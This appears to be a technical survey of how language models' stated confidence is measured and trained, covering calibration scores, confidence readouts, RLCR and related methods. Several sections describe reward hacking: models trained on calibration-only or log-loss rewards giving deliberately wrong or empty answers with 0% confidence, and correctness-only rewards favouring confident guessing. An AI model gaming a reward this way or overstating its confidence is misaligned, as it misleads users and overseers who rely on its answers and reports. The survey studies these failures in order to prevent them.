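# Calibrating an AI model's confidence: training the stated confidence or shaping the reasoning behind it

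## What calibrated confidence is, how to measure it, and the two ways to train for it

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated language model gives 200 answers with 70% confidence in each, about 140 of them are correct. The idea is decades older than language models. Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts in a weather journal in 1950, and researchers still use it.

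Calibration matters because people and programs act on a model's confidence. For example, a system can accept the answers a model is sure of and send the rest to a person. But as Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, this kind of filter doesn't catch wrong answers given with high confidence.

Developers can improve calibration in two broad ways. They can train the model on a score that compares its final stated confidence with whether its answer was right. Or they can shape the reasoning that comes before it, through prompts, more thinking time or rewards during the reasoning. The two approaches overlap because the usual training method changes the reasoning even when only the stated confidence is scored.

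### Language models and reasoning traces

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. To write, it draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draws are random, the same question can lead to different answers on different runs. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first fit the parameters to a very large body of text, which gives a base model. They then train this model further to follow instructions (instruction tuning) and often to reason.

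A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. It affects the model's stated confidence because each token depends on all the text before it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) represent a response as a trace $r$, an answer $a$ and a confidence $c$, in that order. The model draws the confidence from $\pi(c \mid x, r, a)$, the probabilities of the possible numbers given the question $x$, the trace and the answer. The confidence can therefore change in two ways. Training can change how the model turns a given question, trace and answer into a number, or the trace can change, and the same model will then produce a different number.

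Calibration has an exact definition in these terms. For every confidence level $v$, the share of right answers among those with confidence $v$ must equal $v$:

$$P(\text{right} \mid c = v) = v$$

Calibration is a property of a model on a set of questions. Nobody can check a single "70%" on its own, because the answer it describes is either right or wrong. A model can also be calibrated on trivia but not on algebra. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that once the answer is written, its objective chance of being right is 0 or 1. The uncertainty belongs to the predictor, which has limited information and computing power.

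### Four ways to read a model's confidence

*CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, lists four sources for a model's confidence: the number the model states, the probabilities of its tokens, the agreement among several samples, and a probe of the model's internals. These are the confidence readouts, and they can give different values for the same answer.

The easiest measure to get is the stated number, which papers call verbalized confidence. The model is asked to write down how likely its answer is to be right. This takes one run and access only to the text, so it works even on a model behind a company's interface. The weakness is that models often state high confidence even when they are wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models, and fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers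 clustered at the top of the scale along with the right ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models of three to nine billion parameters that give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Token probability gives a measure of confidence without asking the model how confident it is. The model assigns a probability to each token as it writes its answer, and an engineer can multiply or average these. This requires access to the probabilities, which a commercial interface may not give, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes. The result also partly reflects how likely the model is to use a particular wording, rather than its confidence in the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of France's capital,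 where "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence all mean the same thing but split the probability between them. The problem mostly disappears for multiple-choice questions, where the whole response is one letter.

Reasoning adds a different problem, because the model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning trace before it writes the final one. The last step is then close to copying, so the answer's probability is close to 1. Damani and colleagues found that the answer's token probability was badly inflated on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other method in their comparison, so inflated probabilities can still be informative.

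To measure agreement among samples, one runs the model many times on the same question and groups the answers by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to reduce each response to a short canonical answer, then take the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 14 of 20 runs reduce to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. By this measure, they found base models well calibrated on question answering, although nobody had trained them for it. Both instruction tuning and chain of thought broke the calibration. Their explanation is that a base model can be calibrated in this sense when it can predict, before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed across meanings. That prediction is hard when the answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet written.

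Measuring agreement takes much more compute, though. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) puts the increase at an order of magnitude and adds that agreement gives one score per question, so a careful trace and a sloppy one get the same score. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Training one requires access to those activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. A probe can pick up information that the stated number lacks. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports probes that separate right answers from wrong ones moderately well on the same items where stated confidence is near chance. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't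 Say* (2026), which covers 3,020 responses by a forecasting model, the probe and the stated number ranked answers about equally well, but the probe's values were much closer to the true frequencies. A probe also works partway through a trace, before the model has given an answer. Probes are less reliable on unfamiliar material. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* that the gains from probes are often strongest on the kind of question they were trained on. If the probe and the stated number differ, that raises the separate issue of faithful confidence, which is whether the model's words match its internal certainty. Stated confidence can be faithful or unfaithful whether or not the answer is right.

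### Three scores and a worked example

Three scores appear in nearly every paper. All of them depend on whether each answer is correct, which is decided by an exact match with a reference, a maths checker or another language model acting as judge. A bad judge can therefore make a calibrated model look miscalibrated.

Expected calibration error (ECE) follows the definition of calibration most closely. Sort the answers into bins by confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten), take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

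$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The best possible ECE is zero. ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also report a positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Wang, Zuo and colleagues report that a model of about seven billion parameters had an ECE of 0.132 on the maths set MATH-500 but a positive calibration error of zero, so all of its error was underconfidence.

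The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over answers. Lower is better. Suppose an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model states $q$. The expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and the only part that depends on $q$ is smallest when $q = p$. A score whose expected value is best at the true probability is a proper scoring rule, and this property makes the Brier score suitable as a training target. Plain absolute difference lacks it. With a true chance of 70%, an honest "70%" costs 0.42 on average under absolute difference, and a false "100%" costs only 0.30.

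AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the confidence values rank the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

Two imaginary models give the same ten answers, six of them right. Model A states 60% confidence every time. Its answers fall into one bin with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is 0. The squared error is 0.16 for each right answer and 0.36 for each wrong one, so its Brier score, the mean over all ten, is 0.24. Every right answer ties with every wrong one in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B states 90% on the six right answers and 20% on the four wrong ones. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.1 in the first bin and 0.2 in the second,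 so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14. Its Brier score is 0.022. In all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence, so its AUROC is 1.

Model A's ECE is zero and Model B's is not, but Model B is more useful for deciding which answers to check, because Model A's confidence contains no information about which four are wrong. Relabelling Model B's 90% as 100% and its 20% as 0% would bring its ECE to zero too, but no relabelling would make Model A's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Something close to this happens in some real training runs. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained a model with a reward based on the Brier score, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, as the model shifted its stated confidence among a few numbers it used often.

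AUROC alone isn't enough either. A model that stated 99% on the right answers and 98% on the wrong ones would have a perfect AUROC of 1 but an ECE near 0.4. The Brier score penalizes both faults, but it also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. A model that gets 95% of easy questions right and always states 95% has a Brier score of about 0.05, far better than Model A's 0.24, even though it is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A paper should therefore report at least ECE, AUROC and accuracy.

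### Checking a claim that a model is calibrated

Four checks catch most of the trouble.

1. Did every method use the same readout? Ma and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B, an open model that many of these studies use, before any training of their own. Its average ECE over five maths sets was 0.311 by token probability and 0.435 by stated number. Fan and colleagues reread their trained models by averaging over the probabilities of the digits instead of sampling one number, and the AUROC of the model with no calibration training rose from 0.775 to 0.864 in mathematics. That put it slightly ahead of a calibration-trained rival that it had trailed. Mixed readouts are common all the same. In the main comparison by Wang, Zuo and colleagues, some methods use a probe, one uses stated numbers and another uses token probabilities. Such a table compares whole packages, and it can't say how much of a gain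 came from training.

2. Is accuracy reported beside calibration? Damani and colleagues found that rewarding right answers and nothing else lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37. That looks like progress until one sees that accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% while AUROC slipped from 0.54 to 0.50. A model that wrote "100%" on every question would get the same 0.37. The opposite trick exists as well: a model that gives deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated and useless.

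3. Are there enough questions? AIME, an American maths competition popular in these papers, supplies 30 problems a year. At 40% accuracy, the luck of which 30 problems turn up moves the share of right answers by about nine percentage points either way, and ten bins leave three problems in each on average. Wang, Zuo and colleagues sample 32 responses per AIME problem, which steadies the estimate for those problems but adds no new ones. Training runs vary too. Fan and colleagues give the ECE of one method on code as 0.182, plus or minus 0.070, over three runs that differ only in their random seed.

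4. Does the test include unfamiliar questions? The best model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.03 there and 0.21 on average over six other datasets. Someone who will use a model on their own questions should care more about the second figure.

### Reinforcement learning and credit across tokens

Most of the training in this field is reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what was rewarded. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes how this applies to text. The state is the question plus the tokens so far, an action adds one more token, and the reward arrives once, at the end. In correctness-only reinforcement learning (RLVR, for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards"), the reward is 1 if the final answer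 matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The reward does nothing to limit confidence, because a lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation, and an honest "I'm not sure" before a wrong answer earns nothing.

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, say eight, and a checker scores them. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the spread of the scores. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. If three of the eight are right, the average is 0.375, so before any division each right response has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one has −0.375. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

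The algorithm's most important property for calibration is that it gives every part of a response equal credit. Mishra and colleagues prove that when the reward comes only at the end, every token in a response receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler at the start.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shows that the algorithm still recovers token-level credit in expectation over many samples. A filler phrase appears about equally often in good and bad responses, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out, while a step that improves the odds of a good response appears more often in good ones and becomes more likely overall. In any single batch, the signal for a given token is noisy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists methods that reduce this noise by splitting a response into segments and giving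 each its own advantage.

### Output training, process shaping and where they overlap

Output training uses a calibration signal that scores only the final confidence against the correctness of the final answer. The best-known example is RLCR (Damani and colleagues), which rewards a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. Process shaping is any intervention on the reasoning itself, through a prompt, more thinking time, or rewards on intermediate states such as a prefix (a reasoning trace cut off partway).

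These definitions sort methods by what their designers aim at. What a method actually does depends on where the training signal applies and on what the model must write before it states a confidence, two questions that papers often merge. The training signal may apply to the final confidence or to points inside the trace, and prompting involves no training signal. In a method called CoCA, the model states its confidence before it answers. In *CALIBER*, it states one confidence before reasoning and another after. In RLCR, it writes a trace, an answer and a passage on what might be wrong, in that order, and then states its confidence.

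RLCR therefore changes both the reward and the text before the stated confidence, so either could be responsible if calibration improves. Telling the two effects apart requires testing models with and without the reward, each with and without the passage of doubts, as Damani and colleagues did. Many papers report results only for both changes together.

The two methods are even harder to separate because every token in a response shares the credit for its reward. Suppose two responses to the same question give the same wrong answer. The first notes in its trace that a key fact is missing and states 30% confidence, while the second has no such remark and states 95%. The Brier penalty is 0.09 for the first and about 0.90 for the second, so the first has the higher advantage, which applies to all its tokens, including those in the remark. If this pattern holds over many samples, the model will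 write more such remarks, even though the reward doesn't depend on the trace.

Three cases show how differently the two questions can come out.

| Case | Where the training signal applies | What comes before the confidence | Effect on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate classifier | On the classifier's own output | The model's usual trace and answer, which the classifier takes as input | None |
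| A prompt asking for doubts | Nowhere | A trace plus a passage on possible errors | Direct |
| A reward on final confidence after free reasoning | On the final number, with credit to every token | Whatever trace the model produces | Indirect, through shared credit |

The classifier is the clearest example of output training. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of their base model to read a question and a finished response and predict whether the answer was right, leaving the reasoning model's parameters unchanged. This approach requires running two large models, and the confidence is no longer the reasoning model's own. A prompt that asks for doubts is the clearest example of process shaping, because the parameters stay fixed and only the text changes. Rewarding the final confidence is output training by definition, but it is also where saying that "only the output was trained" is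 most likely to mislead.

Some methods try to separate the credit for correctness from the credit for calibration. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe a two-stage approach that first trains the model to answer, then tunes its confidence without further optimizing the reasoning. Ma and colleagues train both together but mask the signal, so that the reasoning and answer tokens receive credit only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. When they removed the separation, average accuracy on five maths sets fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. The drop in accuracy is good evidence that a calibration reward affects the reasoning. The rise in ECE is harder to interpret. RLCR also pools its rewards but reached an ECE of 0.139 in the same paper, so something else about the variant without separation probably contributed to the rise.

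Even a mask doesn't fully separate the reasoning trace from the confidence, since both come from the same parameters. Fan and colleagues keep the credit separate, and their model writes its answer before its analysis of confidence, so the analysis can't affect that answer. Yet when they trained without the analysis, accuracy in mathematics dropped from 75.3% to 70.9%, while ECE barely changed. Accuracy also fell on code. The size of the drop in mathematics deserves some caution because it comes from one training run, but practice at analysing confidence seems to have changed how the model solved problems.

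Some methods belong to both categories by design. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains with the confidence a model states about its final prediction, which fits the definition of output training, and with the confidence it states about its reasoning, which is a signal about the process.

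## Training the stated confidence on right and wrong answers

### Why rewarding only right answers leaves a model overconfident

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a stranger it has no information about. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers therefore favours guessing over "I don't know", which always scores zero. It also gives a wrong date the same score whether the model expresses certainty or doubt.

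Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under right-or-wrong grading, declining to answer is never a model's best response, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine grade strictly right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so training a model to admit uncertainty may lower its place on the leaderboards.

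Base models have less of this fault. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. They trace the early calibration to the pretraining loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. If the model's probabilities for some group of texts were all too high by the same factor, scaling them down would lower the loss. Pretraining therefore tends to remove this mismatch, while a correctness reward has no term that penalizes it.

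But the reward doesn't directly push the stated number up. In the correctness-only runs by Damani and colleagues, the model never stated a confidence during training. Afterwards, the researchers added an unfinished sentence about its confidence for the model to complete, and almost all the numbers it gave were between 90% and 100%. The model had already been overconfident before those runs, and the reward did nothing to correct that.

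Token probabilities have the same problem. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models before training them. The models gave their final answer a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and dataset, whether the answer was right or wrong. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no calibrated responses to reinforce.

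The same team also fine-tuned the models on correct answers. For the largest model, on a multiple-choice set of everyday-knowledge questions, this cut ECE from 0.168 to 0.060, compared with 0.148 after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness. But the fine-tuned model answers without reasoning first, so its answer token isn't a copy of a conclusion it has already written. It also got 81.3% of questions right, against 83.8% for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

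Kalai and colleagues propose a different way to grade. Each question comes with a confidence threshold $t$ and the instruction to answer only above it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with chance $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.2 on average and one with a 70% chance is worth −0.2, so the model should give the first and withhold the second.

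Their proposal is for benchmarks, but developers can train on similar rewards. Damani and colleagues tried one that gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Accuracy on HotpotQA held up at 62.1%, but when they told the model not to abstain and asked for its confidence, its ECE was 0.31. A single threshold only teaches a model whether an answer's chance of being right is above or below that threshold, so training has to score the stated confidence itself to produce a usable probability.

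### Supervised fine-tuning on confidence labels

The most direct way to train a model's stated confidence is to show it the number it should have written. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans did this in 2022. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict its confidence from a question and an answer, using its measured accuracy as the target, according to Damani and colleagues.

*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models that reason before they answer. Its method, confidence-supervised fine-tuning, has three steps.

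1. The model answers each training question ten times, with a reasoning trace each time.
2. The share of right answers becomes the label. If seven of the ten are right, the label is 70.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model to write that label after its trace and answer. Only the confidence tokens count towards the loss, so nothing in the training data tells the model how to reason.

They trained on about 750 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. On the GSM8K test set, the ECE of a three-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.207 to 0.057, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81. A smaller Qwen model's ECE improved similarly, but its AUROC rose less, from 0.50 to 0.68.

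The label is an average of ten outcomes, so it is much less noisy than a single right-or-wrong outcome. But like agreement among samples, it gives one value per question, so training on it can teach a model which questions are hard for it, but not how to tell a good attempt at a question from a bad one. Consistent with this, Jang and colleagues found that the calibration curves looked broadly alike whether they asked for the confidence before or after the reasoning.

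The training also unexpectedly changed the model's reasoning. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, and its responses grew more than a quarter longer, mostly on questions where it stated low confidence. In the lowest confidence group, responses were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's average. The traces contained remarks such as "let me double-check", followed by a recalculation. Using GPT-4.1 as the judge, Jang and colleagues found self-checking in 20% of the trained model's responses and under 1.5% of the untrained model's.

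The training never scored those reasoning tokens, so the change must have come through the parameters that reasoning and confidence share. How this happened is unclear, but the labels mattered. When the researchers replaced them with random ones as a control, accuracy fell by 2.1 points, almost back to the untrained level, and most of the extra length disappeared. But ECE rose by only 0.05, so about two-thirds of its improvement remained. Most of that remaining improvement probably came from moving the stated numbers away from the top of the scale.

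Some of the accuracy gains warrant caution. On MATH-500, which the models hadn't trained on, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 56.6%, while the Qwen model's rose only from 55.0% to 56.4%. A 15-point gain is large for training that included no maths answers, and the results have no error margins.

The position of the stated confidence also mattered. When the researchers trained the Llama model to state its confidence before reasoning, its accuracy on GSM8K fell below the untrained model's. The drop was sharp unless they added a penalty for drifting from the original model's reasoning.

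### Classifiers and probes trained afterwards

A developer can leave the reasoning model unchanged and train a separate classifier to grade its responses. Damani and colleagues trained two such classifiers, one with log loss and the other with squared error, on responses from a model they had trained only for correctness. They also trained a linear probe on the activations of that model's last layer.

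On HotpotQA, the log-loss classifier had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. The squared-error version was within 0.02 of it on both measures. The reasoning model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on the same responses, no better than chance. So the responses contained signs of error that the stated confidence did not reflect. The linear probe detected these signs much less well than the classifiers, with an AUROC of 0.55.

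In another experiment, the researchers tested whether a written passage of doubts helps a classifier. They trained classifiers of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, either on plain responses or on responses that included such a passage but not the stated confidence. The passage helped the two smaller classifiers. The largest did about equally well without it, presumably because it could find the weak points in a solution by itself.

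This approach can't lower accuracy because it doesn't change the answers, so it is a natural baseline for any method that retrains the reasoning model.

### RLCR and the incentive for honest confidence

RLCR puts the confidence into the reward. If the outcome is $y$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the stated confidence is $q$, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

An answer given with 100% confidence earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0.

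To see what this encourages, take an answer with a true chance $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

In the right-hand form, only the last term depends on the stated confidence $q$. It disappears when $q = p$, so for any given answer, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its actual chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so among honestly labelled answers, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. With $p = 0.7$, stating 70% confidence gives an average reward of 0.49, while claiming certainty gives 0.40.

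Damani and colleagues prove both properties, but the second one compares only answers whose confidence is already calibrated, which isn't the case at the start of training. If a model states 100% on everything, its expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being correct is $2p - 1$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. The model could therefore do better on hard questions by writing nonsense and stating 0%. Training has to lower the model's stated confidence before the model learns to do this. That seems to happen in practice, since the correctness and calibration parts of the reward both rose smoothly in the training curves on HotpotQA.

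The calibration term can also be weighted too heavily. If a developer doubled its weight, the expected reward for an honest answer would be $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 0.5. The model would then earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence than by honestly attempting a hard question. This incentive is absent for every value of $p$ only if the calibration term is weighted no more than the correctness term.

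### How calibration rewards can favour wrong answers

The same problem is much worse when correctness has no weight. Under the Brier score alone, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $-p(1-p)$ on average if the model states its confidence honestly. That is −0.21 at $p = 0.7$ and 0 at $p = 0$, so an answer that is sure to be wrong scores better than one that is probably right. An answer that is sure to be right would also earn 0, but a wrong one is far easier to produce.

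According to Damani and colleagues, the earlier methods SaySelf (2024) and Rewarding Doubt (2025) reward only calibration, the first with the Brier score and the second with a log loss clipped to keep it finite. Both teams developed their methods on tasks that don't need a reasoning trace. For comparison, Damani and colleagues took the model they had trained only for correctness and continued training it with the Brier score alone. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) were both zero.

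Masking prevents this by applying the calibration reward only to the passage of doubts and the stated number, as Rewarding Doubt did to keep training stable. With masking, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. AUROC was only 0.53, however, so the stated confidence had moved to about the right average but barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

A milder version of the collapse to zero can be harder to spot. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with Rewarding Doubt. None collapsed, but the one built on Mistral, an open model, declined to answer 34.5% of the HotpotQA questions.

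Adding a correctness reward to log loss doesn't fully solve the problem. With equal weights, an honest answer earns

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ the expected reward is about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. An honest attempt earns more than a deliberate error only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. The expected reward falls as the chance of being right rises from 0 to 27%. Weighting correctness more heavily reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a weight of 5, deliberate errors still earn more than answers with less than about a 2% chance of being right. The problem arises because the log loss for a confident mistake has no upper limit, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

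Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a random process with five possible outcomes and had to predict the next one. The prompt allowed it to answer "−1" with 0% confidence instead. With log loss in the reward, the model soon chose "−1" almost every time, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration. With the Brier score, it kept predicting outcomes, got 34.4% right and had an ECE of 0.02.

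The game was designed to encourage collapse, with low odds on every question and an explicit way to opt out. On HotpotQA, the log-loss version didn't collapse, but its accuracy (59.5%) and ECE (0.07) were both somewhat worse than with the Brier score. The risk of collapse therefore depends on the data, and anyone using log loss should track accuracy on the hardest questions during training.

### RLCR's results on familiar kinds of questions

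Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, in two runs. One used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with only one, and a third with neither, so the model saw many questions on which low confidence was the right response. The other run used 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large maths collection. The researchers kept only problems with numerical answers, because errors by the automatic checker had made training unstable.

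The model wrote 32 responses to each question. An extra reward, with the same weight as the calibration reward, encouraged it to follow the required format. The researchers also left out GRPO's usual division by the spread of the scores, because they thought this might help the model learn from extreme cases of miscalibration.

The HotpotQA columns below are for 1,000 test questions with all the necessary evidence. The maths columns are averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and Big-Math.

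| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Maths accuracy | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Correctness-only training | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Same, with log-loss classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Same, with linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 72.9% | 0.65 | 0.13 |
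| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| RLCR after a warm-up | not tested | not tested | not tested | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 |

RLCR kept almost all the accuracy of correctness-only training and removed most of the calibration error. An ECE of 0.03 is about as good as the test can detect, because a perfectly calibrated model would also score around 0.03 on 1,000 questions by chance. The model's stated confidence also covered the whole range, while the correctness-only model's stayed almost entirely near the top.

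RLCR's lead over the classifier is less clear. The two AUROC values on HotpotQA, 0.69 and 0.66, each have a margin of ±0.04, so their ranges overlap. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, like those used in training, RLCR's ECE was 0.08 and the classifier's was 0.13. In mathematics, plain RLCR and the classifier had the same ECE, but the classifier was much better at ranking answers. The best argument for RLCR on familiar questions is that it needs only one model.

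The mathematics averages include GSM8K, where the correctness-only model had a lower ECE than RLCR (0.05 versus 0.12). The correctness-only model tended to state very high confidence, which happened to match its accuracy of about 90% on that benchmark. On MATH-500, where it was right 59% of the time, the same tendency produced an ECE of 0.43, compared with 0.12 for RLCR.

Damani and colleagues attribute the weaker ranking in mathematics to vague doubts. In one problem, the model had to work out how many different films five friends had watched, given several overlaps between their lists. It failed to subtract two of the overlaps and answered 71 instead of 63. The doubts it wrote were about the wording of the problem and didn't mention the missed overlaps, and it stated 60% confidence. To get more specific doubts, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of DeepSeek-R1, a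 stronger reasoning model, checking a solution step by step. This warm-up raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, level with the classifier, but lowered accuracy on other kinds of questions.

RLCR also worked less well on some other models. With OLMo-2, an open seven-billion-parameter model, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 after RLCR and 0.38 after correctness-only training. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.23 and 0.36, respectively. AUROC was only 0.58 for both RLCR models. The ECE of 0.03 may therefore not carry over to a different model, even with the same training questions.

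Another limit is that the model learns to predict the checker's verdict, which isn't always correct. One HotpotQA question, with all the useful paragraphs removed, asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The RLCR model reasoned that he had appeared in French and Italian films but that the text never gives his nationality, and it answered "French" with 40% confidence. The correctness-only model asserted that he was American. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so a checker that requires an exact match would mark "French" as wrong. If a checker is often this strict, training on its verdicts will make a model look underconfident to a human reader.

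### Whether the stated numbers are consistent

A model can be calibrated on average even if its stated confidence changes at random from one run to the next. Damani and colleagues tested for this by fixing an answer and having the RLCR model rewrite its passage of doubts and its confidence several times. The confidence varied little for most questions, and averaging the repeats lowered the Brier score only modestly. The confidence varied more when the model also redid the reasoning, which is reasonable because different traces can lead to different answers or support the same answer more or less well.

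A model's stated confidence can also be inconsistent across answers. If only one answer to a question can be right, the model shouldn't give one answer 80% confidence in one run and a different answer 70% in the next. The researchers collected the different answers a model gave to each question, averaged its stated confidence in each, and added up the averages, which should total at most 100%. RLCR's totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA. On other datasets they often exceeded 100%, though by less than the correctness-only model's totals.

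The reward can't prevent such contradictions, because it scores each response separately. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, addresses this by training a model to list several answers in one response, each with its own confidence, and applying the Brier score to each one. If only one answer can be right, the model also earns a reward for keeping the total confidence at or below 100%. In one of the paper's medical examples, the model lists tuberculosis at 40%, then pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each.

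On a diagnosis dataset with several acceptable answers per case, a single list of three diagnoses contained 0.77 correct ones on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate runs of ordinary RLCR. The list also used less than half as many tokens. But its first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from ordinary RLCR. The method therefore suits a doctor who wants a list of possibilities to rule out better than someone who will act on one answer.

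### Calibrating the spread of answers instead of a stated number

Yu and colleagues doubt that the stated number is the right thing to train. They found that a Llama model trained with RLCR gave substantial probability to several different confidence numbers, even for one fixed answer. Its stated confidence also varied between responses with the same meaning but different wording, and didn't track how often its answers agreed. They conclude that methods like RLCR calibrate how a model reports confidence but don't affect its actual uncertainty about the answer.

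Some variation in confidence between responses with the same answer is justified, because one response may derive the answer carefully and another may reach it through a lucky mistake. Variation in the confidence stated for a single fixed answer is more worrying, because a user sees only one of the possible numbers. Damani and colleagues found little variation in a similar test on a different model, so the amount probably depends on the model and the measurement method.

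The alternative from Yu and colleagues drops the stated number and uses agreement among samples as the confidence. This works only if right answers agree with each other and wrong answers don't. A correctness reward does nothing to bring that about. It gives zero to every wrong answer, so a model can learn to repeat the same mistake every time and look certain. Their reward, which they call CSR (calibration with semantic reward), targets this directly. For each response, a judge model finds the share $a$ of the other responses in the group that mean the same thing. The response then earns

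$$y + \lambda\,[\,y\,a + (1-y)(1-a)\,]$$

where $y$ is again 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A right answer earns more when others agree with it, and a wrong answer earns more when it stands alone. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

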